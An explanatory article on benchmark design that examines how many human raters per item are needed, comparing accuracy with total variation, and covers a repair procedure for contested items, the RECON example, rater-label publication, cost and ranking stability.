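Suppose people split 70–30 on whether a comment is toxic. Model A says "toxic" 70% of the time and model B 60%. With one rater and one answer from each model, A matches the rater 58% of the time and B 54%. With 100 raters and 100 answers from each model, the majority answer will nearly always be "toxic" for the raters and both models, so accuracy hardly separates the models. But B's share of "toxic" answers is still ten percentage points below the raters' share, and total variation measures that gap more precisely as the number of raters grows.

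Pandita and colleagues also report how often A came out ahead in simulations based on the toxic comments, with a smaller distortion and 2,500 ratings:

| Raters per item | Items | A ahead on accuracy | A ahead on total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 500 | 70% | 78% |
| 25 | 100 | 56% | 77% |
| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

With one rater per item, the two metrics are equivalent, because each answer either matches or does not. Accuracy got steadily worse with more raters and fewer items, although many of the simulations that A did not win were probably ties. With total variation, 250 raters on each of ten items did barely better than one rater on each of 2,500 items.

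### What "more than ten raters" leaves out

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of the research for a wider audience, Korn and Welty (2026) write that builders "often need more than 10 raters per item". The Decoder reported this as "at least ten are needed" in *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*. But for accuracy, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five datasets. Korn and Welty also advise adding items rather than raters when the aim is to match the majority vote.

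Ten raters may also be more than a builder needs for total variation. At the budgets in the first table, the confidence interval for the difference between the models was narrowest with one to eight raters per item. The interval shows how large the difference might be, while the significance test is only for detecting a difference.

A simpler score shows why spreading ratings over more items can give a more precise result. If the score is the average share of raters who agree with a model, then

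squared standard error = variance between items / items + average variance within items / (items × raters per item)

With a fixed budget, the last term stays the same however the builder splits the ratings, but the first term grows as the number of items falls. Suppose 70% of raters agree with the model on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between items. With 1,000 ratings, the standard error is 1.4 points for 1,000 items with one rater each, 2.4 points for 100 items with ten raters each, and 6.5 points for ten items with 100 raters each.

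Some of the splits that look best would also make poor benchmarks. On DICES, 500 ratings with 80 raters per item cover only six conversations. For the job tweets with 12 labels, 250 ratings with 240 raters per item cover a single tweet. This can work in a simulation that treats items as interchangeable, but six conversations cannot represent the many ways a chatbot's reply might be unsafe.

The larger panels are also mostly extrapolated from fewer real raters. The toxic comments and job tweets each had five real raters, and only one of the five sources, DICES, has 80 or more raters per item. Pandita and colleagues did not check their results on new ratings, which they say their lab could not afford to collect.

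### Close models and raters' habits

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) ran similar simulations for rating scales. They concluded that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common metrics. With 1,000 items, they found that at least 25 raters per item are needed to compare models by mean absolute error, the average gap between a model's mean rating and people's.

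That number depends heavily on how similar the models are. In these simulations, the distortion is the most by which model B's mean rating on an item can shift, so its values don't correspond to those in *Forest vs Tree*. The table gives the total ratings needed for mean absolute error:

| Dataset | Distortion 0.2 | Distortion 0.1 | Distortion 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 500 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
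| Product reviews | 1,000 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Abuse of chatbots | 2,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Hate speech about Brexit | 10,000 | 100,000 | not reached |

Halving the distortion at least quadrupled the number of ratings needed. The real Brexit dataset has 1,120 tweets with six raters each, or 6,720 ratings, which is too few for even the easiest of these comparisons. So no fixed number of raters can guarantee a reliable result.

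Both studies treat every rating as independent, but a strict rater may be strict on every item. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), resampled real ratings and kept track of who gave them. On DICES, with 30% of model B's answers changed at random, accuracy needed 5,000 ratings with 40 raters per item, and a distance between label distributions needed 1,000 ratings with 100 raters. The follow-up also distorted the answers differently, so raters' habits are not the only reason these numbers are higher than the earlier 1,000 and 500.

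A comparison within the follow-up isolates the effect better. Groups of raters had labelled the toxic comments in batches of 20. When the simulation kept these batches together, the number of ratings needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. Benchmark builders should therefore consider the number of raters as well as the number of ratings, since 5,000 ratings from 40 people carry less information about the public than 5,000 from 1,000 people.

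### A procedure for contested items

A builder doesn't have to give every item the same number of raters. The following procedure saves most of the extra ratings for items on which they could change a decision:

1. **Run a pilot.** Ask about five people to label each item in a random sample, mark every answer they find reasonable and give a short reason.
2. **Check the key.** If the majority or several strong models disagree with it, have someone who has not seen the key work out the answer independently.
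3. **Diagnose the cause.** Use the raters' reasons to look for slips, missing knowledge, ambiguity, vague categories and differences in values.
4. **Reword the item if context is missing.** Then ask new raters, because the first group has already seen the old version.
5. **Add raters if the spread remains.** Five votes reveal little about a single item. Estimate the label distribution from the new votes alone, because the old ones led to the item's selection.
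6. **Keep, set apart or remove the item.** Keep it with one answer if only one is right, however many people missed it. Set it apart if several answers remain defensible. Remove it if the builder cannot repair it, or if it falls outside what the benchmark is meant to measure.

The pilot can also show whether the main study needs more items or more raters. The Stanford AIMS Lab describes how to divide the variation in scores among its sources and calculate how many items and raters would give a target reliability. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies a similar method to model calls. In a pilot with 30 MMLU questions, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the next calls went to the 170 remaining questions before any went to new prompt wordings. Allocating calls this way roughly halved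 the error.

### Four items worked through

**A wrong key.** In step 2, the economists in the pilot agree on an answer to the MMLU question about the imported entertainment system, but their answer differs from the key. The builder doesn't need more raters and should correct the key, keep the question and rescore the answers that models have already given.

Raters sometimes disagree because an item lacks context. Those who disagree about whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory might explain their answers by mentioning football or a wartime slur. The builder could add that a fellow Packers fan said it at a game, then ask new raters. If they agree, the reworded item can join the uncontested ones. The new version no longer tests whether a model notices the ambiguity, so a builder who cares about that could also keep the original and accept both answers.

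**Some items have two defensible readings.** In the SNLI pair about the parachute, one reader may count gliding down as falling to safety, while another may object that the first sentence doesn't mention any danger. Neither reader is missing a fact that the builder could supply, and 100 raters split evenly. The item belongs in a separate contested set, where the builder can accept both answers or score how well a model predicts the split.

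**A split between groups.** In the DICES conversation about "the lynching tree", 36% of White raters and 70% of Black raters called the chatbot's reply unsafe. If the raters' reasons suggest that some of them did not recognise the reference, the builder should explain it and ask again. If the split remains, the builder should add raters from each group. The margin of error on the 34-point gap is about 27 points with 25 White and 23 Black raters, and would fall to about 13 with 100 raters from each group.

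Collecting more ratings would not determine the answer key. A benchmark of the general public's judgement could weight each group by its share of the population, while one meant to catch replies that any large group finds unsafe could use the result from whichever group rated the reply unsafe more often. The builder should state the choice and publish both groups' results.

### Repairing ambiguous items in RECON

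*RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) provides a real example of repair. It tests whether AI agents can follow long case files in which later evidence overturns earlier conclusions. Software computes the answers from a structured version of each case before a language model writes the case up as prose.

Three engineering students independently answered each of 200 sampled questions, using only the relevant evidence. Their majority answer matched the key on 173. On the other 27, the majority contradicted the key or was unsure. Two further students then worked out those 27 answers without seeing the key, and a third settled any differences between them:

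| Finding | Questions |
|---|---|
| The raters had made an error | 20 |
| The question was ambiguous | 7 |
| The key was wrong | 0 |

A common error was missing later evidence. For example, some raters judged a transaction by an early bank record that a later fraud alert had overturned. If Moharir and colleagues had removed all 27 questions, they would have lost 20 that were sound but difficult.

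Moharir and colleagues reworded seven ambiguous questions before testing any models, and removed two others that they could not fix. The reviewers confirmed that each reworded question supported only the answer in the key, but they already knew the intended answers, so labels from new raters would have been a stronger check.

Raters had flagged eight other questions as ambiguous. Moharir and colleagues kept these and reported results with and without them. The best accuracy among systems that had to read the case files changed only from 22.4% to 22.5%, but eight of 1,414 questions could not have changed it much. The seven reworded and eight flagged questions make up 7.5% of the sample. If the 1,214 questions outside the sample are similar, about 90 of them are ambiguous too.

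### Publishing each rater's labels

Vote counts are enough to measure the spread of answers to an item, but publishing each rater's labels lets other researchers compare groups of raters or correct for strict ones.

Each rater needs an anonymous ID that stays the same across items. Pandita and colleagues say that public benchmarks often leave these IDs out, and they found few datasets suitable for their follow-up. The dataset should also record which version of an item the rater saw, which batch it belonged to and every answer the rater accepted. Without the version, for example, votes on an ambiguous question could get mixed with votes on its repaired form.

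Releasing labels carries some privacy risk, because in a small panel a rater's age, ethnicity and region may be enough to identify them. A builder may need to publish broad categories instead, or give the full details only to approved researchers. Developers could also train models on the published labels, which is a reason to hold some items back.

### Reporting agreed and contested items separately

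Suppose a benchmark has 800 agreed items and 200 contested ones:

| Model | Agreed items correct | Contested items with a defensible answer | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 55% | 87% |
| Y | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The combined scores are equal, but X is better for questions with clear answers and Y is less likely to give an indefensible answer where people disagree. Separate scores show this difference and let the builder use accuracy for the agreed items and another metric, such as total variation, for the contested ones.

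The builder should choose the rule for dividing items into sets before seeing any model's results. Otherwise it would be easy to pick the dividing line that most favours a particular model. The builder should also publish the rule and the number of items in each set. If the builder removes items, a list of them with reasons would let readers check whether the removals changed the mix of subjects.

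### Cost

Extra raters cost money, but a benchmark builder can add them only where the first raters disagree. Suppose 1,000 items get five raters each, and 200 contested items get another 20. The total is 9,000 ratings, compared with 25,000 if every item had 25 raters. A small random sample of the items on which the first five raters agreed should also get extra raters, because five people will vote unanimously about one time in 16 even when the population is evenly split.

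Model graders can reduce the cost further where they are accurate. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) calculates how often to buy an expensive rating in addition to a cheap one. The cheap ratings cover more items, and the expensive ones correct their errors. If the cheap ratings are too inaccurate relative to the variation in the expensive ones, the best policy is to buy an expensive rating every time. Savings are therefore more likely on items where a builder has already found that the grader's ratings match people's well.

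### Comparability with older scores

Scores from a changed benchmark can't be compared directly with older results. If a model scores 90% on agreed items and 60% on contested ones, and one item in five is contested, its overall score is 84%. Removing the contested items would raise the score to 90% even though the model hadn't improved.

The solution is to number each version, keep the old one available and score some models on both. Evaluators who saved the models' answers can apply a corrected key or leave out an item without running the models again. They need new answers only for reworded or new items.

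*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) supports comparing models on shared items. It assumes that a score combines the model's quality, the item's difficulty and random noise. Under that assumption, an evaluator can estimate the difference between two models most precisely by giving both as many of the same items as possible, because a shared item's difficulty affects both scores equally and cancels out.

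### Less certain rankings

Contested items can make rankings less certain if each one has a single keyed answer. Suppose models A and B each match the key half the time, independently, on 200 contested items. The difference between their scores on these items has a standard deviation of ten items. If A leads by eight items on the rest of the benchmark, B will overtake it by chance about one time in five.

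This is a good reason to keep such items out of an accuracy ranking, but the builder does not have to delete them. The builder can rank models by accuracy on the agreed items and score the contested ones with a different metric. In the DICES simulation, total variation needed fewer ratings than accuracy to identify the better model, so contested items can help distinguish models if the metric uses the whole label distribution.

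If the two rankings differ, a single combined ranking depends on how much weight the builder gives each set. Someone choosing a model for content moderation might reasonably want a different weight from someone choosing one to answer factual questions.
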